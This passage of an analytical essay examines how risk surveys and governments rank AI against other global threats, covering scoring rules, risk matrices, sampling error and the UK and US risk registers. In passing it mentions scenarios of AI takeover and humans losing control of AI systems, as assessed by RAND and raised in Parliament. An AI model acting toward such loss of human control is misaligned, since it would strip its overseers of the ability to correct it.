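Publishers can combine the two approaches only if they avoid counting the same harm twice. In an invented example, cyberattacks cost a country £50 billion a year, misinformation costs it £30 billion, and failures of AI systems cost it £15 billion. Without AI, cyberattacks would cost £30 billion and misinformation £20 billion. AI is therefore responsible for £45 billion, made up of £20 billion of the cyberattack costs, £10 billion of the misinformation costs and the £15 billion from its own failures.

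| Method | Cyberattacks | Misinformation | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets only its own failures | £50bn | £30bn | £15bn (3rd) | £95bn |
| AI's share moves from the other entries to AI | £30bn | £20bn | £45bn (1st) | £95bn |
| AI's share appears in both places | £50bn | £30bn | £45bn (2nd) | £125bn |

AI can rank first, second or third on the same facts. The lists that put it first and third are both correct, as long as readers know which method the publisher used. The list that puts AI second is wrong as an account of total losses because it counts £30 billion twice.

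Double counting does less obvious damage in a perception survey, because nobody adds up the scores. It matters when readers treat the entries as separate problems, for example by counting the technological risks in the top ten or by dividing a budget among the entries.

Moving AI's share to AI does not always prevent double counting either, even on a list made up only of drivers. If a cyberattack succeeded only because the criminals had AI and the victim had weak passwords, removing either cause would have prevented it. The £20 billion of losses from extra cyberattacks could then be counted in full under both AI and "poor security".

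### How the WEF's AI entry changed

In 2022, AI did not have its own entry in the World Economic Forum (WEF) survey. It was the first of six examples under "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", followed by brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. The WEF surveys people in the autumn and publishes the results the following January. It separated AI from the other technologies in the autumn 2023 survey, according to its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024).

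Plotting the old and new entries as one line on a graph would be misleading because the old score combined opinions about AI with opinions about brain implants and the metaverse. The remaining frontier technologies now rank 33rd over two years and 25th over ten, so including them may well have lowered the old score. Concern about AI was probably rising at the same time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could come from the new wording, a change of opinion or both, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

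In the same revision, the WEF moved misinformation, which AI affects, from its societal category to its technological one. It also removed "Failure to mitigate climate change" and other failures of governance, because it wanted the list to focus on core risks rather than on the actions or inaction that expose people to them. The UN's top risk, inaction on climate change, is therefore of a kind that the WEF deliberately excluded.

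In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the WEF also used a separate list for its question about the current year. In 2023, respondents chose up to five risks from a list of 20, where AI appeared only in "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation". The same survey's two- and ten-year questions listed AI and misinformation separately. Since the 2024 survey, respondents have chosen one risk from the full list of 33. AI newly entered the top ten for the current year in January 2026. That ranking can fairly be compared with the one from January 2025, but not with the one from January 2024, when AI in general was not an option.

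The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes more changes, made for the 2024 survey. "Technological power concentration" became part of a broader economic entry that also covers minerals and other resources. The WEF merged unemployment with lack of economic opportunity and added an entry for online harms. It also renamed "Cyber insecurity" as "Cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime to the entry on crime.

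In 2025, the WEF went back to the name "Cyber insecurity", and the current definition includes ransomware, data theft and online fraud. It said the new name would clarify the risk and that the basic concept of each entry was broadly consistent with earlier years. But the crime entry fell 14 places on the ten-year list that year, the largest fall of any risk. Some of that fall may have happened because cybercrime was no longer one of the entry's examples, even if respondents were no less worried about criminals.

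The World Economic Forum defined its AI entry in the same words in its 2024 and 2026 editions, so changes to the definition cannot explain AI's one-place rise on the ten-year list between 2025 and 2026. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) describes technology-related risks as "freshly concerning", but only three of the five editions from 2022 to 2026 had an AI entry. Misinformation, now the highest-ranked technological risk over both two and ten years, also joined the technological category during that period.

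## How answers are turned into ranks

Each survey's publisher turns hundreds or thousands of answers into one ranking, and the surveys that rank AI use five different rules to do so. The choice of rule can move AI from the top of a list to the bottom even if respondents' beliefs stay the same.

### Five scoring rules

In the table, N is the number of people who answered the question.

| Survey | What each respondent does | Score of a risk |
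|---|---|---|
| WEF, current year | Chooses one of 33 risks | Votes for the risk ÷ N |
| WEF, two and ten years | Rates each risk's severity from 1 to 7 | Sum of the ratings ÷ N |
| Allianz | Names up to three risks | People who named the risk ÷ N |
| AXA, 2025 edition | Picks a top five from 25 risks, in order | 5 points for each first place, 4 for each second, down to 1 for each fifth |
| United Nations, 2024 edition | Rates each of 28 risks from 1 to 7 for likelihood, and again for severity | Likelihood × severity |

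The World Economic Forum's current-year vote mostly measures likelihood. Respondents choose the risk "most likely to present a material crisis", so a risk must be severe enough to count as a crisis, but any severity beyond that makes no difference. Someone who expects a trade war and also sees a small chance that AI will kill millions of people should vote for the trade war, and the result won't reflect their concern about AI.

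The World Economic Forum (WEF) ranks risks on its two- and ten-year lists by their average severity rating and does not ask about likelihood. Its request for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk is ambiguous. A respondent who thinks an AI disaster would be terrible but very improbable could give it a 7 for how bad it would be, or a 2 for how much harm to expect. The results suggest that many people do not rate the worst case. Natural disasters unrelated to the weather, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, came last of the 33 risks on the ten-year list, although a large enough eruption would be worse than almost anything else there. Respondents may have marked these disasters down as unlikely, or they may have pictured an ordinary earthquake. The WEF cannot tell which, since it does not collect separate likelihood ratings.

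Allianz lets each respondent name up to three risks and reports the percentage who named each one, so its percentages can add up to as much as 300. The 32 per cent who named AI therefore can't be compared directly with the 4 per cent who chose it in the WEF's current-year vote. If every Allianz respondent named three risks, AI received about 11 per cent of the votes, still well above the WEF's 4 per cent.

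Respondents to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) choose their top five risks by potential impact over the next five to ten years, and AXA scores these choices from 5 points down to 1. This system is close to one that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. The United Nations uses the same points for its separate question about which risks deserve priority.

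Rules that count more than one choice help a risk that many people worry about but few put first. Suppose that 100 people all consider AI the second most serious risk. Forty of them put war first, 35 climate change and 25 a recession, and their remaining choices are scattered over the rest of the list. AI gets no votes under the WEF's current-year rule. Under Allianz's rule all 100 people name it, and it comes first. It also comes first under AXA's rule, with 400 points, while war gets 200 points from its first places and a few more from lower ones. This could partly explain why AI does better with the two insurers than in the WEF's vote, but we would need the individual answers to measure the effect.

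The UN almost certainly calculates a risk's importance by multiplying its ratings for likelihood and severity. Its annex calls importance a "compounded variable" that combines the two, but gives no equation. The published scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, which is too high for the sum of two ratings from 1 to 7 (at most 14) but possible for their product (at most 49).

It is unclear whether the UN multiplies each person's ratings of likelihood and severity and then averages the products, or averages the ratings first and then multiplies. The two methods can give quite different scores. If half the respondents rate AI 7 on both questions and the other half rate it 3 on both, the averages are both 5 and their product is 25. The individual products are 49 and 9, which average 29. On the UN's 2024 list, four points separated 17th place from 4th. If people disagree about AI more than they do about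 pollution, and those who think an AI disaster likely also tend to think it severe, averaging the products would favor AI.

Publishers also have to decide how much weight to give each group of respondents. AXA appears to count every expert equally, and 48 per cent of its experts in 2025 were in Europe. AI came 5th in Europe, 3rd in the Americas, 3rd in Asia Pacific and the Middle East, and 2nd in Africa. Geopolitical instability finished two places above AI worldwide because European experts put it first, while experts in the other three regions put it 4th. The average of the four regional places is 3.25 for both risks. Weighting the regions equally would probably have removed most of the gap between them, but it would also have given 128 people in Africa as much total weight as 1,720 in Europe.

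### One set of beliefs, four scoring rules

Suppose five people consider three dangers over the next ten years: a heatwave, a pandemic and an AI disaster. They agree on how many people each danger would kill, but not on how likely each one is.

| Danger | Deaths if it happens | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | 200,000 | 95% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Pandemic | 8 million | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
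| AI disaster | 1 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

To fill in a survey, they must convert these beliefs into scores from 1 to 7. For likelihood, they divide the range from 0 to 100 per cent into seven equal bands, so 1 means below about 14 per cent and 7 means above about 86 per cent. For severity, 1 means up to 100 deaths, and each further point raises that limit tenfold, until 7 covers everything above 10 million.

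| Rule | Heatwave | Pandemic | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of votes for the likeliest danger | 3 (1st) | 2 (2nd) | 0 (3rd) |
| Mean severity | 5 (3rd) | 6 (2nd) | 7 (1st) |
| Likelihood × severity, averaged | 29 (1st) | 22.8 (2nd) | 7 (3rd) |
| Expected deaths | 150,000 (3rd) | 3.36 million (1st) | 1 million (2nd) |

The heatwave's likelihood scores are 7, 7, 7, 4 and 4. Multiplying each by its severity of 5 gives 35, 35, 35, 20 and 20, which average 29. The pandemic's likelihood scores are 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, and its severity is 6. All five people give the AI disaster 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity. Expected deaths are calculated from the original beliefs. The average chance of an AI disaster is 0.1 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of a billion is a million.

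AI ranks 1st, 2nd or 3rd depending on the rule. Multiplying the scores puts the heatwave first and AI last, although by these people's own beliefs the heatwave has the smallest expected loss and AI's expected deaths are more than six times the heatwave's.

The scores also hide the belief that matters most, which is how likely people think an AI disaster is. If the five people put the chance at one in 250 on average, expected deaths would rise to 4 million and AI would overtake the pandemic. All five could still tick 1 for likelihood, because the lowest box covers all chances up to about 14 per cent. The expected deaths from AI could grow 140-fold without changing any answer on the form.

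Expected loss is not always the best measure. A government deciding how many hospital beds to prepare for next summer has good reason to look at the heatwave first. Expected loss also depends heavily on the probability of an event that has never happened, and people's estimates of such probabilities differ widely, as they did for AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Counting votes avoids the need for these estimates, but only because it doesn't take the event into account.

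### What a seven-point scale leaves out

If each point on a scale from 1 to 7 stands for the same amount of harm, and 1 means a thousand deaths, then 7 means seven thousand. A disaster that killed a billion people would be a million times worse than one that killed a thousand, but it could score at most seven times as high.

The five people above avoided this problem by making each point worth ten times the one before. A seven-point scale then covers a factor of a million, which is just enough to hold both disasters. This creates a new problem when a publisher averages the scores. If 1 means a thousand deaths, 4 a million and 7 a billion, two respondents who answer 1 and 7 have an average score of 4, or a million deaths. The average of the deaths they have in mind is about 500 million, which is 500 times higher. Some people would welcome the lower figure because it stops one alarmed respondent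 from deciding the result. But the case for ranking AI first often depends on a small chance of an enormous loss, and averaging scores removes much of that loss before the risks are ranked.

Multiplying scores on a tenfold scale goes wrong for another reason. Each score is a kind of logarithm, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, so the scores should be added. Suppose the likelihood scale also has tenfold steps, from 1 for one in a million up to 7 for certainty. A danger with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 7 has one chance in 100,000 of killing a billion people, which makes 10,000 expected deaths. A danger that scores 4 on both has one chance in a thousand of killing a million, which makes 1,000 expected deaths. Adding the scores gives 9 and 8, which ranks the dangers correctly, while multiplying them gives 14 and 16, which reverses the order.

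The surveys do not define the numbers on their scales beyond brief labels. The World Economic Forum labels 1 as low severity and 7 as high. The United Nations' severity scale runs from "No impact at all" to "Extremely severe impact". On its likelihood scale, 4 means "Neither likely nor unlikely", so one chance in ten and one in a million both belong near the bottom. The deaths of a few million people and the end of humanity would probably both get a 7 for severity.

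The UN respondents seem to have seen serious harm from AI as fairly likely by 2050, not as a rare catastrophe. AI scored 31.0, which is what a risk would get with about 5.6 for both likelihood and severity. With the example's scores of 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity, it would have scored 7. Most respondents were probably thinking of inequality, bias and misinformation, which are in the UN's definition of the AI entry. Space-based events, which include asteroid impacts and are rare but possibly enormous, came last.

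### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Organisations often make the same calculation on a grid called a risk matrix. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Multiplying two scores from 1 to 7 is equivalent to using a matrix with 49 cells, each containing the product of its two scores.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10 per cent in his example. One reason is that a single cell holds hazards of very different sizes. Another is that the matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

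Cox's most striking example uses a matrix with only four cells. Probability and harm each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both is rated low, and one above 0.5 on only one of them is rated medium. In the example, worse hazards are rarer, with probability equal to 0.75 minus harm. A hazard with a harm of 0.35 therefore has a probability of 0.40 and an expected loss of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a harm of 0.65 has a probability of 0.10 and an expected loss of only 0.065, but the matrix rates it medium. Under this assumption, every hazard rated low has a larger expected loss than every hazard rated medium. Cox called such matrices "worse than useless", since a manager who used this one to pick the larger of two risks with different ratings would always be wrong and would do better by tossing a coin.

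He also argued that severity ratings are partly subjective whenever the outcome is uncertain. If an AI failure would probably cost a company £1 million but might cost it £1 billion, a cautious manager and a bold one could put it in different severity columns while agreeing on the facts.

Cox recommended using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind them, not giving them up. Those who defend matrices have mostly done so on practical grounds. *What's Right with Risk Matrices?*, an essay by the Australian risk consultant Julian Talbot whose title answers Cox's, treats them as useful despite their flaws. A matrix is quick to use, requires no statistical training, and makes a committee explain why it thinks one danger is worse than another. Organisations also often lack the data for anything more exact, and a made-up probability of 0.3 per cent can be more misleading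 than "unlikely".

*Improving Risk Matrices* (E. S. Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each band's upper limit is a fixed multiple of the previous band's. This removes much of the distortion when hazards differ by factors of thousands. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (Nijs Jan Duijm, 2015) gives advice for people who keep using matrices, but suggests a diagram with continuous scales for comparing or adding up risks from different activities.

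The practical defence is strongest for a company that sorts its own hazards and discusses the results. It is much weaker for a worldwide list that compares AI with asteroids and debt crises, because the dangers differ more in size and nobody discusses each rating. Duijm's advice to switch to continuous scales applies to this kind of comparison.

Still, Cox's worst case may not fit the UN's list, because it requires the more severe dangers to be the less likely ones. The United Nations reports that respondents saw the leading environmental risks as both highly likely and severe. When the two ratings rise together, multiplying them causes fewer ranking errors. But they may rise together because people who are worried about a risk tend to rate it high on every question, in which case the second rating adds little information.

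### How close the scores are

The gaps between the UN's 2024 scores are small when converted back to the seven-point scale. If likelihood and severity had equal ratings, climate inaction, in first place with 37.2, would have about 6.1 on each scale. AI, in 17th place with 31.0, would have about 5.6, only half a point lower. Even the space-based event, in last place, would have about 4.8 on each, which is above the middle of the scale.

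Sampling error is the part of a survey result that depends on who happened to answer. The UN does not print how widely the answers varied, so a rough estimate needs an assumption. Suppose the individual importance scores for AI have a standard deviation of 12, meaning that they typically lie about 12 points from the average. With 1,111 respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

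1.96 × 12 ÷ √1,111 ≈ 0.7 points.

With a different but equally good sample, AI's score could have been anywhere from 30.3 to 31.7. Seven risks scored in that range in 2024, from the breakdown of cybersecurity in 14th place to the collapse of social cohesion in 20th, so AI could have taken any of those places.

Comparing two editions combines the errors of both, so the margin is about 1 point. AI could gain or lose that much between surveys without any change in public opinion. In 2024, a gain of 1 point would have moved AI from 17th to joint 13th, and a loss of 1 point would have moved it to 21st. A move of four places in the crowded middle of the list can therefore happen when opinion hasn't changed. The gaps are wider at the top, so a move of even one place there can reflect a real change of opinion.

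Vote counts have the same weakness, especially at the lower end of the ranking. AI's 4 per cent in the WEF's vote for 2026 came from about 52 of 1,302 people. The margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, so AI could rank anywhere from 6th to 10th. According to the WEF's key findings, every risk below the top ten had 2 per cent or less, and twelve had 1 per cent each after rounding. At most a dozen votes therefore separate 18th place from 29th.

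The severity averages are harder to judge because the World Economic Forum (WEF) does not list the scores beside its ranks. Up to 1,105 people rated each risk. If individual answers typically fell about 1.5 points from the average, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.09 points. If the 33 averages were also spread evenly over two points of the scale, neighbouring risks would be 0.06 points apart, and a risk's rank could be off by one or two places either way. AI's rise from 6th to 5th on the ten-year list is therefore too small to mean anything by itself. The gap between 30th place over two years and 5th over ten is far too large to be chance, and the WEF reports that AI had one of the largest increases in severity score between the two periods.

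These margins are minimums, because the formula assumes a random sample. The WEF invites people from its own network. The United Nations received 1,786 responses in 2024 and removed 675 of them, including 511 from people who had completed less than 53 per cent of the questions. If those who gave up were less worried about global risks than those who finished, the scores are too high, and a bigger sample would not correct them.

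A change in who is surveyed can also look like a change in opinion. In AXA's 2025 survey, AI rose three places to 7th among the general public. That year, AXA also added Türkiye, Egypt, Ireland and Brazil to the countries it polled, dropped Australia, and warned readers to allow for these changes when comparing results.

### One UN survey, several orders

The UN's 2026 survey produced separate rankings for importance, imminence, interconnection and preparedness from one set of answers. Large-scale war was the only risk in the top six on all four, allAfrica reports, but inaction on climate change ranked first on importance.

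To measure imminence, the UN asks respondents when they expect a risk to do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. In the 2024 survey, the choices were "currently occurring", one to seven years, eight to 15 years, 16 to 25 years, and after 2050. The UN reports the share of people in each category and computes an average. In 2026, 36 per cent expected large-scale war to do such harm within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years.

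These answers moved war up 16 places on imminence, Xinhua reports. On importance, war rose only from 10th place into the top six, behind climate inaction. A reader who saw "up 16 places" without the name of the measure might wrongly think that war had passed climate inaction as the most important risk.

The table shows where AI and frontier technologies, which share one entry in this survey, stand on each measure.

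| Measure | How the UN scores it | AI's place in 2024 | What the UN and the news reports give for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Likelihood × severity | 17th of 28 | Concern "rose sharply"; top ten in Europe and North America |
| Imminence | Average expected date | 1st for harm expected in one to seven years, with 42 per cent | No place for AI |
| Interconnection | Links that respondents draw between risks | Outside the ten most strongly linked | No place for AI |
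| Preparedness | Average of three ratings from 1 to 7 | 21st | 24th |

In 2024, 42 per cent of respondents expected harm from AI in one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk. This does not make AI the most imminent risk, because each person could choose only one period for each risk, so a risk that most people thought was already happening could not have a high share for a later period. For example, 84 per cent said that misinformation was already occurring, which left at most 16 per cent for all the other periods together. For 2026, Xinhua's list of large rises in imminence includes financial crises, supply chain collapse and cybersecurity but not AI. The list may be incomplete, so AI could also have risen, though probably by less than war did.

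A risk can also rise in the importance ranking because others fall. The United Nations reports that the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics dropped more in 2026 than that of any other risk. In 2024 they ranked 11th and 12th, 1.3 and 1.1 points ahead of AI. If they lost more than that, AI would have gained two places even if concern about AI had not increased. Similarly, war's climb of 16 places in the imminence ranking would by itself push 16 other risks down one place each, whether or not anybody thought they had become more distant.

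In the 2024 survey, the same 1,111 people put AI at the top of the list of risks expected in one to seven years and rated 16 other risks as more important. A journalist could have accurately reported either result.

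## How governments decide whether AI can be assessed

Survey respondents can rank AI as soon as it is listed as an option, but officials who compile a national risk register must describe each danger as a specific emergency before they can score it. The UK government has done this for 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, but it classes AI as a different kind of risk and leaves it off the risk matrix.

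### Scoring an emergency

The UK government published the latest edition of its register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the method, and the example of a pandemic shows how it works.

Officials begin by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they imagine a pathogen not yet identified that makes up to half the population ill. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations then challenge the scenario.

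Next, officials put the scenario in one of five likelihood bands: under 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, or over 25 per cent. The pandemic is in the 5 to 25 per cent band. The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. This makes a flood hard to compare with a cyberattack. An attack with a 4 per cent chance over two years belongs in the 1 to 5 per cent band. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.96^2.5), one band higher.

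Officials also score the impact from 1, for minor, to 5, for catastrophic. They consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment, and base the score on the most severe consequences. The pandemic, a national power cut and a failure of the water supply each get a 5. The two scores determine the scenario's position on a five-by-five grid.

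The grid's impact scale has a top score, as the UN's seven-point scales do, so human extinction could score no higher than a national power cut. If officials thought AI had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone within five years, the expected loss in the UK alone would be almost 70,000 lives. But the scenario would go in the lowest likelihood band, below the power cut. Putting AI on the grid could therefore make it look less serious than leaving it off.

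### AI in the UK's documents

The government divides risks into acute and chronic, and puts only acute risks on the grid. Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The guide gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, along with climate change and microbes' growing resistance to drugs.

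AI is one of 26 risks covered in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the UK government published in July 2025. For each risk, officials describe the present situation, how it might develop and how it is linked to other risks. They did not sort the risks into likelihood bands because they considered traditional probability-based assessments less effective for risks that are so systemic and long-lasting. The Cabinet Office said it left chronic risks out of the 2023 National Risk Register to make the register easier for emergency planners to use, and because those risks needed their own process. Neither explanation implies that the risk from AI is small.

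AI can still affect the grid through other entries. The officials responsible for each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. The guide's main example is cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers. Defence Online (2026) links the government's update to AI's effect on the sophistication and spread of such attacks. Of the seven risks added in 2026, three concern cyberattacks or failures of data infrastructure, and a fourth is a wider failure of digital systems like the global IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. If AI raised the chance of one of these attacks from 4 to 6 per cent, the entry would move up a band, but the word "AI" would not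 appear on the grid.

A danger with no existing entry is harder to include this way. In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would contain scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all risks under review so that the register has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness, and that the register already covers AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, 2026). None of the seven risks added in July was a loss-of-control scenario.

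The chronic label fits some of AI's effects, such as a slow loss of jobs, much better than it fits an AI system that disables a payments network over a weekend. The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event needing an emergency response, and the payments failure would meet that definition. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the heatwaves and floods it worsens are placed separately on the grid. Officials will also write scenarios about things that do not exist yet, as the pandemic entry does with an unidentified pathogen. But they can base that scenario on earlier pandemics, and there has been no loss-of-control disaster to base one on.

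Officials could also decide that such a disaster fails the plausibility test. But that test excludes highly unlikely extremes, so they would first need to judge how likely the disaster is. Evidence that is too weak to support a probability is also too weak to show that the probability is very low.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested a partial way round this when it reviewed the 2023 register. It argued that officials should assess both how likely acute risks are and how vulnerable the country is to them, including how well existing protections work and how fast a crisis would develop. Officials could ask whether operators would notice a misbehaving AI system, and how quickly they could shut it down, without agreeing on how often AI systems might misbehave.

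For now, the government explores AI's future mainly through scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures and calls the course of AI's development highly uncertain. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". A minister can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in all five futures, but not to decide whether to spend more on AI than on flooding, which is the kind of choice the grid is meant to inform.

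Officials had already been cautious about forecasting AI in the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which looked no further than 2025 because the technology was changing quickly and experts did not agree on how to measure and compare AI models. These reasons are sound, but they mean that the faster AI changes, the shorter the period officials feel able to assess, and the more of the danger falls outside it.

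### RAND's comparison of six threats

The United States has tried to assess AI alongside other global threats. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of dangers that could set back civilisation or end it. For this purpose, the US Code limits existential risk to human extinction. PRIA's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026), a web guide to the law, explains that the resulting report must estimate the cumulative risk over the next 30 years.

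The two agencies commissioned the groundwork from a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on six threats in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of what they call human capability, such as health and control over one's own life. The table gives their findings on likelihood and evidence.

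| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends partly on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | No figure; human behaviour raises the chance | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered ones |
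| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for tipping points |
| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear when and with what global effects |
| Asteroids and comets | An impact that devastates the globe about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |

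The last two rows convert easily into the 30-year figures Congress wanted. The chance of a supereruption is about 30 in 15,000, or 0.2 per cent, and the chance of a globally devastating impact is about three in a million. Geologists and astronomers can estimate these chances because both kinds of event have happened many times.

For AI, Willis and colleagues described consequences without estimating their size. They thought AI would mostly amplify other dangers, for example if a faulty warning system led a leader to order a nuclear strike. They also considered a takeover in which humans permanently lose power to AI systems. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also argued that nobody had shown how losing control of a highly capable system would lead to a global catastrophe.

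The RAND team also reported surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction, and in a similar 2019 survey the median was 2 per cent. The team treated these figures as a record of what the AI community believes and did not adopt them as estimates.

Some of RAND's evidence is now old. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described a dispute over whether rapid progress in AI was a passing phase. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science reported that AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity, and its key findings included that capabilities would continue to increase. This weakens any argument that powerful AI is far away, but it does less to answer RAND's other objection, that the steps from a powerful system to a catastrophe are unclear.

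Willis and colleagues did not make probabilities central to any of the six assessments. Evidence on several threats was too sparse, and they doubted that even carefully structured interviews with experts could make up for the lack of evidence. They also thought a single measure would hide more than it showed when one threat depends on asteroid movements and another on government decisions. They preferred to describe how each disaster could unfold, so that planners could see where to intervene.

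Their own report shows the problem with lacking such a description for AI. They listed ways to recover from each of the other five threats, but wrote that recovery was "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. They also recommended that governments develop plans once an assessment has adequate evidence, which means the threat with the weakest evidence would get a plan last.

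The government has published little follow-up. RAND's findings do not necessarily represent the department's views, and PRIA, a secondary source, reports that the government had not released a comprehensive assessment of its own by April 2026. In March 2025, the White House's executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, by that November. It is unclear whether the government has published one. *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, a summary from the National Association of Counties (NACo), describes the register's purpose as quantifying risks to critical infrastructure to guide investment. The register could cover attacks on power grids or water systems involving AI, but a global catastrophe would be largely outside its scope.

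### AI as a weapon in other people's hands

Intelligence agencies and foreign-policy experts avoid much of this difficulty by asking who might harm the country. The US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment to Congress describes threats in prose and does not score them on a common scale. In the 2025 edition, the agencies treated AI partly as something states compete over, and judged that China aimed to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (Duley, 2026), a commentary on the latest edition, highlights its passages on AI and quantum computing, and on cyber actors who can prepare attacks on American infrastructure in advance.

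The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, ranks possible conflicts and crises in its yearly Preventive Priorities Survey. It asks American foreign-policy experts how likely each one is to break out or worsen in the coming year and how much it would affect US interests, then sorts them into tiers. Most of the items are conflicts between particular countries or groups, so AI appears mainly as a means of attack, for instance in a major cyberattack on infrastructure. An expert who was very worried about AI could express that worry only by rating such an attack as more likely or more damaging.

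Both formats suit dangers posed by an enemy. An accident that began in an American AI laboratory, with no hostile government or terrorist group involved, would be hard to fit into either. AI's modest place in these exercises is therefore weak evidence of how officials or experts regard such an accident.

### Whether a blank means a small risk

Some analysts hold that nobody should put a number on a risk with no historical record and no agreed scenario. On a grid, a made-up figure looks as reliable as one based on a century of flood measurements, and people will use it to divide up budgets. Willis and colleagues add that a poor estimate is poor whatever its source, because experts without evidence can only report their impressions.

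The opposing view is that leaving the probability blank is also an estimate in practice. Suppose a £100 million government programme would cut the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth. The disaster would kill a million people, and the government values each life saved at £2 million, so the harm is worth £2 trillion. The programme pays for itself if the disaster's probability is above £100 million ÷ (0.1 × £2 trillion), or 0.05 per cent. An official only needs to judge whether the probability is above one in 2,000. Without any estimate, the programme has no calculated benefit and will usually lose out to a project that has one, such as a flood barrier.

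Congress leaned towards this view when it asked for 30-year estimates. PRIA links the law to the lesson of Covid-19, that governments had prepared too little for a familiar danger because no recent pandemic had killed on a large scale. But according to Willis and colleagues, the law requires likelihoods only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible", so it does not settle the dispute.

AI specialists are willing to estimate the risks of AI numerically. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. MIT Sloan describes the 272 participants as specialists in AI risk assessment. They estimated that, if present trends continue, the chance of catastrophic harm within five years is at least 10 per cent in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. A 10 per cent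 chance would put a risk in the same likelihood band as the pandemic on the UK's scale.

The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, only about 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output. The estimates are also hard to combine. If the 18 dangers were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they were all different descriptions of the same few events, it could be close to 10 per cent. A government that copied the figures onto a grid would not know which case applied.

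Nuclear war is a useful test because it has almost no record either. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons. Willis and colleagues quote a 2023 study by the US National Academies that found "little direct evidence" for estimating the probability of nuclear war, so the estimates they collected vary widely. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance at about 1 per cent a year, within a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent, while others were certain that nuclear war would happen or certain that it would not.

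The UK government scores a nuclear scenario even though there is no record to draw on. The scenario is a "nuclear miscalculation" that does not involve the UK or its allies, and the guide's grid appears to give it an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, in the same square as river flooding. Officials have an agreed account of what would happen in a nuclear war, which they lack for AI. Analysts know roughly how many warheads exist, who owns them and what a blast does to a city.

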